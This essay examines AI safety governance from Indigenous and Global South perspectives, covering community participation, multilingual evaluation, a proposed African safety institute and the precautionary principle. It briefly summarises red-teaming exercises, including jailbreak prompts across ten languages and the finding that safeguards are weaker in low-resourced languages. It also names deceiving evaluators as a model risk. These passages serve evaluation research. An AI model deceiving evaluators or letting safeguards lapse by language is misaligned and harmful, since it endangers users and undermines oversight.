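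The Declaration isn't a treaty, and Article 19 is addressed to states, so it doesn't directly bind a company in California. Governments tend to read the article's phrase "in order to obtain" as a duty to seek consent, whereas many Indigenous advocates read it as a right to say no. The less well-known Article 41 may be more useful for AI safety processes. It calls on UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations to establish ways for Indigenous peoples to participate on issues that affect them. The UN climate talks already have a platform for this purpose.

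States also dispute who counts as indigenous. India voted for the Declaration but considers its whole population indigenous, which leaves no particular group with a special claim. A people can also have more than one authority. In British Columbia, elected Wet'suwet'en band councils signed agreements for a gas pipeline that hereditary chiefs opposed. Band members can vote out the councils, which operate under Canadian legislation, while the chiefs hold their titles under Wet'suwet'en law. An outsider who consults only one of them is taking sides in Wet'suwet'en politics. Under Article 18, the choice of representative belongs to the Wet'suwet'en, but a company in a hurry will be tempted to consult whichever authority agrees with it.

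The best-known Indigenous statement on AI is the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Jason Edward Lewis edited after two workshops in Hawaii. It asks developers to work with specific communities and respect their control over their own data. The contributors expect each community to have its own approach, and warn that the paper is no substitute for a relationship with that community. In August 2025, the UN made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples, which drew attention to the subject but did not establish a position authorised by any Indigenous people.

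Some contributors to the 2020 paper also ask whether AI systems could belong to the web of relations, including land and stones, towards which people have duties. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk firmly oppose giving machines this kind of standing. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), they argue that the debate over robot rights distracts from the people whom AI systems harm, including badly paid data workers. Saward mentions similar proposals by political theorists to represent future generations and non-human nature. These proposals fit poorly with Pitkin's requirement that representatives respond to the people they represent, because rivers and people not yet born cannot dispute what others say in their name. People alive today have to do so on their behalf.

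### Who defines the terms

Even when a community chooses its own representative, someone else may have already decided what the discussion is about. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) addresses this problem. Every AI system has what Mushkani calls an ontology, a set of working assumptions about what exists, what can be measured and what counts as evidence. A street may be a place of business, a refuge or a place where the police stop people, but a model may have only a score for how "safe" it is.

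Mushkani calls the harmful version of this simplification "ontological flattening". It has four conditions:

1. The original idea is contested or depends on its context.
2. The system fixes it as a narrow category, measure or rule.
3. Disagreement and uncertainty disappear or get treated as noise.
4. The people affected have no meaningful way to challenge or revise the result.

The fourth condition distinguishes flattening from bias and from ordinary abstraction, which every model needs. Bias means applying labels wrongly or unevenly, but a system can flatten even when it applies its labels with perfect consistency, because the labels themselves are wrong.

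He illustrates the idea with three urban projects from his own research. In the first, 30 community organisations took part over two years in a project to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts and reduced them to six criteria, such as comfort and accessibility. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The researchers used majority votes to turn these into training targets, so a 3–2 split would count the same as a 5–0 split. People preferred the trained model to the original more often than not, but often chose "neutral", which could mean that they saw a trade-off or that they couldn't tell enough from the image.

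The second project predicted how inclusive streets were. Twelve people rated 60 locations on 20 streets, and the researchers applied the resulting model to about 45,000 street images. Participants had linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging, which photographs barely show, and the model can end up treating attractive streets as inclusive ones. A map of its scores could then stigmatise a neighbourhood where people feel at home.

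In the third project, 12 people described 100 urban scenes along 30 dimensions, and the researchers compared their answers with those of seven AI models. On some dimensions, the people disagreed with each other more than chance would predict. Those dimensions have no sensible answer key, so a model's "accuracy" on them means very little.

These cases make the risk plausible but don't show how common it is. Mushkani acknowledges that he is using his own projects as illustrations. None of them is a clear case of flattening by his own test, because the records don't establish what power participants had to revise the results later. The first project even kept its neutral answers.

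### Could Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance work?

As a remedy, Mushkani proposes Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, a set of questions for auditing an AI system from its design to its retirement. Auditors ask whether affected people can contest the categories, whether lived experience counts as evidence, whether participants have power to decide, whether reports preserve disagreement, and who remains responsible after release. They mark each item as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown and attach the evidence, but they don't give an overall score.

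Mushkani's most useful distinction is between different roles in a decision, which are being consulted, helping to design categories, holding a defined right to decide, being able to pause or veto a release, having a right of appeal to a named person, and having a review that must finish before the decision goes ahead. A developer that held a workshop can show that it listened, but it can claim to have shared power only if the workshop's conclusions were binding or the developer had to respond to them.

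Some of this would be easy to adopt. The Network's guidance already covers choosing benchmarks and keeping logs, and it could also recommend that evaluators explain where their categories came from, publish rates of disagreement and abstention, and name someone who must answer objections. Paying participants and translating materials would cost more, but a government institute could afford it.

Speed is a harder problem. Developers now release frontier models every few months, so there isn't time for a two-year process before each one. Such a process could help set definitions that last through many releases, such as what counts as harmful medical advice in a Caribbean creole. It is less useful for hacking tests, which have a right answer.

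Vetoes are the least likely part. The Network can't stop a release, so it has no veto to share, and companies would resist giving one to outsiders. Anyone who offered a veto would also need to know whom to give it to. Mushkani writes of "affected actors" without saying how to choose between an association and a union, or between a band council and hereditary chiefs. His framework requires an auditor to record who had authority, but a community can't use it to decide who should have that authority.

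*Measuring What Matters* (2025) takes a rival, numerical approach. It proposes an AI Pluralism Index, which averages scores for participatory governance, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, all based on verifiable evidence. The index also distinguishes producers that engage people only in their home country from those that do so in several regions, which is a useful check on companies that consult only people in California but describe the consultation as global. An index makes comparison easier, but equal weights mean that a company could partly make up for giving people no power by publishing good documents. Mushkani's separate ratings would still show that lack of power.

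Nobody has shown that his audit improves decisions, or even that two auditors would reach the same findings. He acknowledges both points and proposes that independent raters test the audit on outside systems, record where they disagree and track what changes afterwards. The Network's institutes could run such a trial on a few public benchmarks without giving anyone a veto.

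## Can communities supply the evidence that defines AI safety?

Before a safety institute tests a model, its staff decide which harms to look for. They rely on earlier evidence, most of which comes from rich countries. Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the tests therefore miss much of the harm AI does in Africa. Liz Orembo works for the research organisation Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy.

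Orembo was responding to António Guterres, who had told the first Dialogue that a technology stays safe as it moves between countries if they agree on how to test it. She thinks this assumes that countries already agree on what safety is.

### Orembo's argument

Her argument has five steps:

1. Safety institutes mostly look for model risks, such as deceiving evaluators or helping with weapons and cyberattacks.
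2. Many of the harms that Africans already face are deployment risks. A credit-scoring system shuts out informal workers, a welfare system offers no appeal, or a medical translator fails in a language nobody tested.
3. These harms depend on the institutions and people around a model. A model can therefore pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in another country, although nothing about the model has changed.
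4. Common safeguards, such as transparency reports and voluntary commitments, work only where courts, regulators and journalists can turn a disclosure into consequences.
5. Countries that can't test imported systems depend on evidence from elsewhere, so nobody measures these harms properly and they stay off the agenda.

The third step is right, but it's truer of some of her examples than others. A credit-scoring system needn't contain a frontier model. A digital identity scheme that citizens can't refuse would be just as objectionable if the software worked perfectly. Better model testing wouldn't fix either one. The medical translator is a much better example, because a frontier model may do the translating and an evaluator could find the fault by testing the right language.

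"Passing" a test also means only that evaluators didn't find the problems they were looking for.

### What the Network tests

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mostly supports Orembo's first step. It covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Most of these tests measure capabilities. The document excludes red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It leaves the testing of agents mostly to other guides.

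An evaluator who follows the advice defines her aim and picks an existing benchmark that fits it. She tries out prompts on two to five questions, refines her method on another 70–80% of the questions, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final result. If a model grades the answers, she checks its grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

Suppose Kenya's institute wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya. The document would help its staff run a test but not write one, because it doesn't cover building new evaluations. If nobody has published a suitable benchmark in Dholuo, the staff can barely begin. The Network's members note that companies deploy AI across languages, but don't advise evaluators on which languages to cover or whose judgements to use.

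They do tell evaluators to match the test to real conditions of use, and they warn that automation can lead people to measure whatever a machine can score easily. Local testing would fit this advice, though the advice does not require it. The members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

### Risks that are the same everywhere

Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention. For some of them, local evidence adds very little. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. Those packets would work the same way in Nairobi as in London, so a second test in Kenya would mostly duplicate the first.

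Place still matters in two ways. A country with few security staff will take longer to install the fix, so the same attack can do more damage there. And a model's safeguards can vary between languages even when its abilities don't. The Panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in "low-resourced" languages, which have little machine-readable text, than in English. Someone who wants help with a weapon might therefore get further by asking in one of these languages, so British evaluators have a reason to test in Hausa or Amharic even if they care only about catastrophes.

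### The Panel's findings on the Global South

The Panel's report supports much of Orembo's broader account. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. By one estimate, more than 1,000 languages have the social and digital foundations needed for inclusion but remain unserved. Recent studies suggest that the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages isn't narrowing. Evidence about AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. The Panel also concludes that evaluators must test the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, which is close to Orembo's position.

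The Panel's most alarming example comes from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes". Because of another mistranslation, patients who received intravenous antibiotics were told they had received intravenous insecticides. The Panel doesn't name the system or say how often it makes such mistakes, so the example shows only that these errors happen.

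Orembo also says the Panel warned that AI systems are least predictable in the low-resource environments where much of the Global South lives. The Panel itself refers more narrowly to unsafe outputs in low-resourced languages and to data gaps that reduce performance in local contexts. Poor performance can be predictable. If a translation tool is always bad at Tigrinya, it is dangerous, but a clinic can stop using it. A tool that is usually good but occasionally makes disastrous errors is harder to deal with, because staff learn to trust it. An evaluator could find the first problem from an average error rate but would need many repeated trials to find the second.

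Some of the findings rest on weak evidence. The Panel writes that limited resilience makes the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI, but in one place it cites only a multilingual dataset of stereotypes, which provides no evidence about resilience. The claim is plausible, and the Panel cites other work when it makes a similar point later. One of the two studies behind the finding on unsafe outputs dates from 2024, and developers have replaced their models several times since then.

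The Panel also reports successes. A health assistant in one country's national app reached 93% accuracy in deciding how urgently patients needed care, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a clinical tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and an existing care network made sure that patients got follow-up treatment. The Indian case supports Orembo's claim that outcomes depend on the institutions around a model, since the same tool would have saved far fewer people's sight without clinics to treat the patients it identified.

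### Who writes the questions, and who judges the answers?

The Network has done some multilingual testing of its own. In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with eight other members, including Kenya. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 600, or about 120 per category.

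An AI judge and human annotators assessed the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge didn't always agree with the humans. The participants concluded that future tests needed clearer instructions for annotators and translations that fit the local culture.

Using the same translated questions in every language makes the results comparable, but it limits what speakers of those languages can contribute. A Kiswahili speaker might show that a model explains burglary more readily in Kiswahili than in English, but she can't reveal a danger that the questions don't cover. The Panel's example of such a danger is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which a test designer in Europe might easily overlook.

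A red-teaming challenge in Asia gave participants more freedom by letting them write their own prompts, so they could use what they knew about the prejudices that matter in their own countries. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries, who tried to elicit stereotypes from four models in English and regional languages. Gender stereotypes were the most common type participants found.

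The government exercise drew on local knowledge, but no community led it. The organisers chose the subject, the models and the rules for what counted as a success. The participants were also trying to make the models fail, so their results don't show how often an ordinary user would see the same stereotypes.

Other researchers start from people's lives rather than from a model. *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* (Chagas, 2026) describes Territórios Digitais, a Brazilian study in an Indigenous village and a quilombo (a type of community founded by people who had escaped slavery). Marcelle Chagas founded the laboratory that ran the study with two Brazilian organisations, so she isn't a neutral judge of its value.

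One participant, an Indigenous leader named Cacique Alex, used generative AI to understand a bill that threatened his community's rights. Before acting on the answer, he checked it with someone the community trusted. A benchmark would have tested the AI's explanation but not the person who checked it, even though that person did a lot to make the system safe. But Chagas doesn't say how many people took part, and one case isn't enough to tell how often such checks catch a mistake.

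Her other main case is weaker as evidence about AI. A false rumour that the quilombo had stopped a construction project spread through messaging apps. Threats then forced one of its leaders, Dona Marilda, and her family to leave their home for a time. The harm was serious, but nothing in Chagas's account connects the rumour to AI. Researchers who want evaluators to use this kind of evidence will need to record which system people used, what they asked it and what output it gave.

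Communities rarely control such work. A New York University researcher writes in *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* that a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives found that the vast majority only consulted people about narrow details. In Malawi, the researcher's team is trying to give communities more power over a voice-based crisis-reporting system it is building. Community councils are meant to oversee the system's data, updates and deployment locations. Travel, translation and pay for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget, and community meetings can be too slow for an emergency.

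A test can be simpler than this. Local people could choose which harms to test for, write the questions and decide what counts as a dangerous answer, while a safety institute handled the sampling and statistics.

### Where a finding can get lost

The Tigrinya translations show how much has to happen before a local problem becomes evidence about AI safety. A patient in northern Ethiopia might get a discharge note that mistakenly says she has received insecticides. Someone has to notice the mistake, which is easiest for a person who reads both languages and has seen the English original, but the patient may have only the translation.

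A nurse who spots the error then needs somewhere to report it. She can tell her clinic or the developer, but none of the international safety processes has a duty to answer her. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run a database of AI incidents. Providers of high-risk systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, but only for systems on the EU market. Many findings probably never reach these databases or regulators, because a busy nurse has little reason to fill in a form on a foreign website.

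Access to the model is a smaller obstacle here than in tests for hacking, because anyone can paste sentences into a public translation tool and save the results. But the developer may change the tool before anyone repeats the test, and can then say the problem no longer exists. A researcher can avoid this by testing an open-weight model and keeping a copy, although that may not be the model the clinic uses.

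Next, somebody has to write up the finding, probably in English if it is to reach an international panel. A mistake recorded in a nurse's notebook is unlikely to get that far. Chagas wants long-term research in communities to count as a primary source of evidence rather than a supplementary case study. This would help if the researchers describe their methods well enough for others to check them.

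If the test sentences are public, developers may train on them, and a high score then no longer shows that a model translates well in general. The Network's members therefore suggest keeping questions or answers private. Speakers of a small language might reasonably publish some of their sentences, since they also want better training data, and hold back the rest for testing.

The antibiotics example appeared in the Panel's report despite all of this. It may have helped that eight of the Panel's 40 members come from African countries and that one of them, Vukosi Marivate, works on African languages.

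The Panel's account of the example still leaves out the system's name, the date of the test and the number of sentences, which would have taken one more line to include. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand, trust and use a result. Without tracking down the Panel's reference, a clinic can't tell whether its own translation tool has the fault, and a developer can't tell what to fix.

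### A safety institute for Africa

Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. She argues that few African countries could build a sophisticated institute alone, so they should pool their experts. Civil society groups would have a central role because they often hear about harms before officials do. The Panel also lists national and regional safety institutes among the things that may help countries build capacity.

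The AU's 2024 strategy on AI already gives such an institute a starting point. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) explains that the strategy names four kinds of risk: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. This definition of safety is much broader than the one most institutes use. A new institute could not test for all of these risks, and some, such as unemployment, cannot be measured by testing a chatbot.

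Orembo doesn't estimate the cost, which could be quite low for language testing alone. Suppose the institute tests one medical translation tool in ten languages, with 1,000 sentences in each, and three speakers judge each translation for $5 per judgement. The 30,000 judgements would cost $150,000. Twenty staff at an assumed $60,000 each would add $1.2 million a year, before offices, travel and computing. Testing frontier models for biological or cyber risks would cost far more, because it requires scarce specialists and secure facilities.

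The institute would face obstacles besides money. Okolo and Raji report that 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide, which makes it harder to collect data from the people existing systems serve worst. Companies abroad can also pay researchers more. Africa has about 2,000 languages, and the institute would have to leave most of them out at first. Their speakers could then make much the same complaint about the AU that Orembo makes about the Network.

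The institute would also need access to models before their release to test for dangerous capabilities. Even Britain's access has proved insecure. An African institute could avoid this problem at first by testing open-weight models and products already on sale. It could also ask to join the Network. The European Union is a member alongside France, so the AU could reasonably ask for a place alongside Kenya.

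Politics may be the hardest part, because governments run many of the identity and welfare systems that Orembo worries about, and an AU institute would answer to those governments. Its staff might find it much easier to criticise a Californian company than a member state's interior ministry. Giving civil society groups seats on the board and a right to publish their own findings would reduce this problem, but member states would have to agree.

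Orembo's fourth step also raises a problem for her proposal. If disclosure achieves little where courts and regulators are weak, an institute's test results may achieve little there too. The AU's strategy is non-binding, and an institute that relied on it couldn't order anyone to withdraw a product.

The best way round this is to test systems that a government is about to buy. In AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to settle first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. A health ministry choosing a translation tool has such a decision to make. If the tool translates "antibiotics" as "insecticides", the ministry can refuse to buy it without going to court or asking the developer's permission.

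## Do precautionary rules protect affected communities or exclude them?

A precautionary rule restricts an activity before anyone has proved harm, because the possible harm is serious. It doesn't wait for proof of a fault, such as a health ministry finding that a translation tool has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Critics say the immediate burden of this caution falls most heavily on poorer countries, which go without useful systems while experts elsewhere look for remote dangers. Defenders say those countries have the most to lose from an accident, which can be true even where the critics are right.

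### Weak and strong versions

The most widely accepted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. States should apply this approach "according to their capabilities", so a poor state needn't do as much as a rich one.

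This is a weak version. It removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't tell a government what to do. Even the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, probably the best-known critic of precaution, does not object to it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls the weak versions a truism, though a useful one when companies demand proof of harm before they accept any regulation.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes a risky activity. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists called for this in 1998, when they met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions of the principle, from weak to strong. Each has a fairly obvious equivalent for AI, though none was written with AI in mind.

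| Version | Rule | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty is no bar to regulation | A government may require safety tests before anyone has proved a model dangerous |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which harm has appeared or seems likely | Safeguards start before a model reaches the ability that evaluators fear |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | A developer must use the strongest known protections against misuse |
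| Prohibitory | No activity unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | No release until the developer has shown that the model is safe |

### How precaution applies to AI

Developers mostly apply precaution through capability thresholds. A company names a danger, such as help with cyberattacks, and describes the level of ability at which it would become worrying. Staff test each new model during development, and if a model reaches the threshold, company policy requires extra safeguards before work continues. This is a margin-of-safety rule, because the safeguards start before the model has hurt anyone. It also resembles Sunstein's recommendation to match the response to the evidence, with more research when the evidence of harm is weak, public disclosure when it is stronger, and legal controls when it is stronger still.

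Pre-deployment testing provides the evidence for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Restricted release is a further step, in which a developer learns more about a model's risks while letting only selected customers or officials use it. Washington's reported order in September 2026 to withhold new models came close to the prohibitory version of precaution.

Some Africans want more precaution than this. Pria Chetty is the executive director of Research ICT Africa, where Liz Orembo works. In *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit*, written after the July 2025 summit in Geneva, Chetty objected that companies' safety frameworks are voluntary and reflect the companies' own view of the threats. She suggested that generative AI models should have to pass rigorous national tests before the public can use them, and that international red lines should explicitly include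 risks in the Global South. Kenya and South Africa also support the Call for Control. These examples don't represent the whole continent, but they show that support for precaution isn't limited to rich countries.

### The harm of delay

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids all of them. Strict testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs, but patients may die while they wait for good ones. A ban on genetically modified crops could keep "golden rice" away from people in developing countries who might benefit greatly from it.

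His discussion of arsenic in drinking water is a closer parallel to AI. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2001 that the cost of removing natural arsenic had forced some water companies to close. Their customers dug private wells, and the water from those was even worse. Similarly, if a developer kept a well-tested model out of a country for a year, some clinics there might instead use a worse model with fewer safeguards.

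The benefits at stake can be large. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) notes that parts of rural India have fewer than one doctor for every 1,000 patients, and that tools for spotting pest-infected crops have reportedly saved small farmers in Tanzania $100 million. But a program that recognises diseased leaves is far below a capability threshold for cyberattacks or weapons, so a rule aimed at frontier models wouldn't delay it. When a rule does delay a new model, people can still use the older ones. They go without only the improvement, which may be small for a farmer and large for a hospital.

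The philosopher Daniel Steel offers the most careful reply to Sunstein. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, first rejects an easier one, which is to ignore any danger that lacks a minimum of evidence. That fails as soon as the dangers of the precaution have the same minimum of evidence behind them. He relies instead on proportionality, the idea that the response should fit the threat, and divides it into two tests:

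1. **Consistency.** The rule that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it.
2. **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the first test, choose the less costly.

Under the rule "if there is some scientific evidence that releasing a model could cause a catastrophe, delay it for testing", a regulator checks consistency by asking whether there is also some scientific evidence that the delay could cause a catastrophe. For a general-purpose chatbot there probably isn't, so the rule can justify a delay. For a system that designs vaccines during an epidemic there might well be, in which case the rule can't justify a delay and the regulator would have to find another precaution, such as releasing the system only to vaccine laboratories. Efficiency then requires the least burdensome version of the precaution, so if three months of testing would find as much as a year, the regulator should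 ask for three months.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but it depends heavily on what "catastrophe" means. A reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Steel never defines the word. Steel counts climate change as a potential catastrophe because many millions of people could suffer severely, but doesn't count the cost of an effective carbon tax, which he puts at 1–3.5% of world output by 2050. The reviewer can't see how anyone is supposed to compare the two. A global percentage also doesn't show who bears the cost. A 2% loss is bearable on average but could be disastrous if it fell mostly on a few poor countries, and someone from those countries would need to be there to point this out.

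Steel also finds many historical cases in which too little caution did severe damage, and relatively few in which too much caution held back something useful. This is evidence for precaution, but the comparison probably undercounts the harm from too much caution, because people who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier usually don't know it, while people poisoned by asbestos can often name the cause.

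A third reply, from Sachs in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version itself. Sachs argues that shifting the burden of proof requires firms to research the dangers of their products before harm occurs, and that it doesn't mean eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. That is reasonable, but Sunstein notes that the rule's effect depends on what the firm has to show. No frontier model would pass if the firm had to show that it carries no appreciable risk. If the firm has to show instead that the risk is acceptable, somebody has to decide what risk people in other countries should accept.

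### An example with two regions

Suppose a developer can release a system now or after a year of testing. Releasing it now gives region A a benefit of 0.5 and region B a benefit of 3, because B has fewer alternatives. Releasing it now also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000 in each region, which the year of testing would prevent. The numbers are invented, and the units could be anything that matters to both regions.

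Each region's expected loss is $\frac{1}{1000} \times 1000 = 1$, so the net values of releasing now are:

$$\text{A: } 0.5 - 1 = -0.5 \qquad \text{B: } 3 - 1 = +2$$

The total is +1.5, so a regulator who adds up the values releases the system now, although A would rather wait. Another regulator might use maximin, a rule that picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Releasing now could lose almost 1,000 in each region, while the worst outcome of waiting is that the two regions miss out on 0.5 and 3. Maximin therefore favours delay, and B goes without something it needs because of a danger it would have accepted, which is the basic result the critics object to.

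Some writers prefer another cautious rule, minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret means how much better off someone would have been had they chosen differently. This rule also favours delay in this case, but it can give a different answer from maximin. Suppose a system would leave a clinic either 1 unit worse off or 10 units better off. The clinic would reject the system under maximin, to avoid the possible loss, but accept it under minimax regret, because rejecting it risks a regret of 10 and accepting it risks a regret of only 1. Maximin is far too strict for many ordinary uses of AI, where harms are limited and benefits are large.

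The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, it sacrifices very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. The example fails at least two of these conditions, because the odds are known and B loses a good deal from the delay. Someone who accepts Gardiner's conditions would have no reason to overrule B on these numbers.

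Now suppose B would lose 4,000 in an accident instead of 1,000 because it couldn't recover. For example, its banks might keep poor backups and its government might be unable to borrow enough to rebuild. B's expected loss rises to 4, and its net value becomes $3 - 4 = -1$. Both regions now favour delay, which is also better overall because their combined net value is −1.5. B favours delay whenever its possible loss exceeds 3,000.

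Nothing about the system has changed. Testers in London might be able to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance, but they can't find out from the model whether B would lose 1,000 or 4,000, or whether it would really gain 3. The answers depend on B's hospitals, banks and public finances, and on what its people would do without the system. So the verdict depends on knowledge that B is much more likely to have than anyone else.

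B's government may overstate the benefit and play down the damage if it wants a developer's investment. It would be worth asking hospital managers, bank supervisors and patients too, since each could give a different figure.

B's own knowledge isn't enough either. Chetty repeats a warning from experts at the Geneva summit that nobody can really test for bugs they haven't seen before. If an accident would cost B 4,000 and a year of testing would catch only half of the danger, waiting would save B an expected 2 and cost it 3, so B should take the system now. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the tests would catch more than three-quarters of the danger.

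Testers can also mislead B by being too cautious. The reviewer of Steel's book worries that harms will be counted two or three times, as when cautious scientists exaggerate a danger and regulators then apply a cautious rule to the exaggerated figure. Suppose the testers' best estimate was 1 in 4,000 but they reported 1 in 1,000 to be safe. B's true expected loss would be 1, and B would unknowingly give up a net gain of 2. Testers should report their best estimate with its uncertainty and leave caution to the decision-makers.

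B might reasonably want some caution of its own. Sunstein observes that most people would choose a certain loss of $20 over a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. People buy insurance for the same reason. If an accident would mean a loss of 2,500 for B, release would still be better by 0.5 on average, but B could sensibly decide to wait.

### Who sets the acceptable risk?

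At present, B's figures rarely enter the calculation. Anthony and colleagues write that developers, most of them in a few rich countries, decide when to release a model, which benchmarks to use and how much error to accept. In their example, developers of a system that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis must choose whether to reduce false alarms or missed cases. The right balance depends partly on the clinic. A false alarm does little harm where a laboratory can check it the same day, but it can lead to months of unnecessary treatment where no laboratory exists.

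Formal rules can also conceal choices about which harms count. Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, argues that the European Union's AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards and lets industry lead in writing them. The people who write the standards then make those choices. She contrasts this with environmental policy, where the precautionary principle came with more openness to different kinds of knowledge and to marginalised groups. This contrast may be slightly too favourable to environmental policy, and she acknowledges that political and economic constraints often limit precaution there too.

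This is a fair description of who holds power, but their power doesn't come from precautionary rules. Without such rules, a developer decides alone how much risk is acceptable and releases the model on that basis. Barbados would gain no say in that decision if Britain and the United States stopped testing models.

The Rio Declaration also contains remedies that people who cite Principle 15 tend to leave out. Principle 11 states that some countries' standards may be inappropriate for others and impose an "unwarranted economic and social cost", especially on developing countries. Principle 19 calls on states to notify other states of activities that may cause serious cross-border environmental harm, and to consult them early and in good faith. Principle 10 calls for public participation, access to information and effective redress. No binding international rule gives countries exposed to frontier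 AI notice and consultation equivalent to those in Principle 19.

### Do distant catastrophes crowd out present harms?

Anthony and colleagues argue that the main AI risks in the Global South today have less to do with systemic failures than with extraction, exclusion and marginalisation. An official from the region might resent spending a summit on loss of control when a faulty welfare system at home is already cutting people off from benefits.

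The objection has some force because time and money are limited. An evaluator who spends the year on bioweapons isn't testing medical translation. But precaution often doesn't fit the official's problem, because it is meant for unproven harms and the welfare system has already failed. Further debate about uncertainty won't help the people who were cut off, who need their payments restored and compensation.

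Precaution can also apply to harms short of the end of the world, since Principle 15 requires only a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In a column in the Gulf Times, Maciej Kuziemski of the European University Institute applied the principle both to existential threats and to nearer ones such as unemployment. He cited a comparison of 19 studies, whose forecasts of jobs lost worldwide ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. A government facing that range can't wait for scientific certainty. It could start by retraining workers or improving unemployment insurance, which are both worth having even if the lowest forecast is right.

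Kuziemski also claims that precaution would give weaker voices more influence, but shifting the burden of proof doesn't guarantee that. If a developer has to prove that its model is safe, the influence goes to whoever judges the proof, and that could easily be the same small group of experts.

### Countries without strong courts or regulators

Like disclosure, a precautionary rule achieves little in a country that lacks the institutions to apply it. *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports on discussions held before the New Delhi summit. It says that risk frameworks often assume mature institutions, stable regulators and administrative readiness, which many countries don't have. The speakers wanted risk models to be adapted to local conditions, rather than countries having to adapt to imported models.

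Chetty's proposal for national tests could either fail to protect people or exclude them. Suppose a small country requires every generative model to pass a national test but can afford only three testers. They might approve models without examining them properly, or take so long that developers skip the country. In that case, its people would lose the models' benefits without gaining much safety.

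Small countries often rely on larger regulators' assessments of new medicines, and they could do the same for AI risks that don't vary from country to country. Local testers could then concentrate on what outsiders miss, such as translation into local languages. Speakers at the Indian discussions wanted similar international arrangements, including common safety thresholds and cross-border incident reporting.

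Weak institutions can be a reason to favor prevention. The usual alternative, making the company pay after the harm happens, requires courts that can hear the case and enforce a judgment against a foreign firm. A bank customer in a country without such courts gains more from a test that prevents an attack than from a right to sue.

The same reasoning applies to whole states. A small economy may have one electricity grid, few security engineers and little money in reserve, so an accident that would disrupt a large country for a week could set a small one back for years. Principle 6 of the Rio Declaration gives special priority to the least developed and most environmentally vulnerable countries. This fits the argument, although the principle concerns aid and development as much as prevention.

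The states least able to recover from an accident are often those with the fewest doctors and teachers, so they may also gain the most from early access to AI. Poverty can therefore increase both the loss from an accident and the benefit of early access. Whether precaution protects or harms the poor depends on both, so neither answer is obvious.

### Unequal access to restricted models

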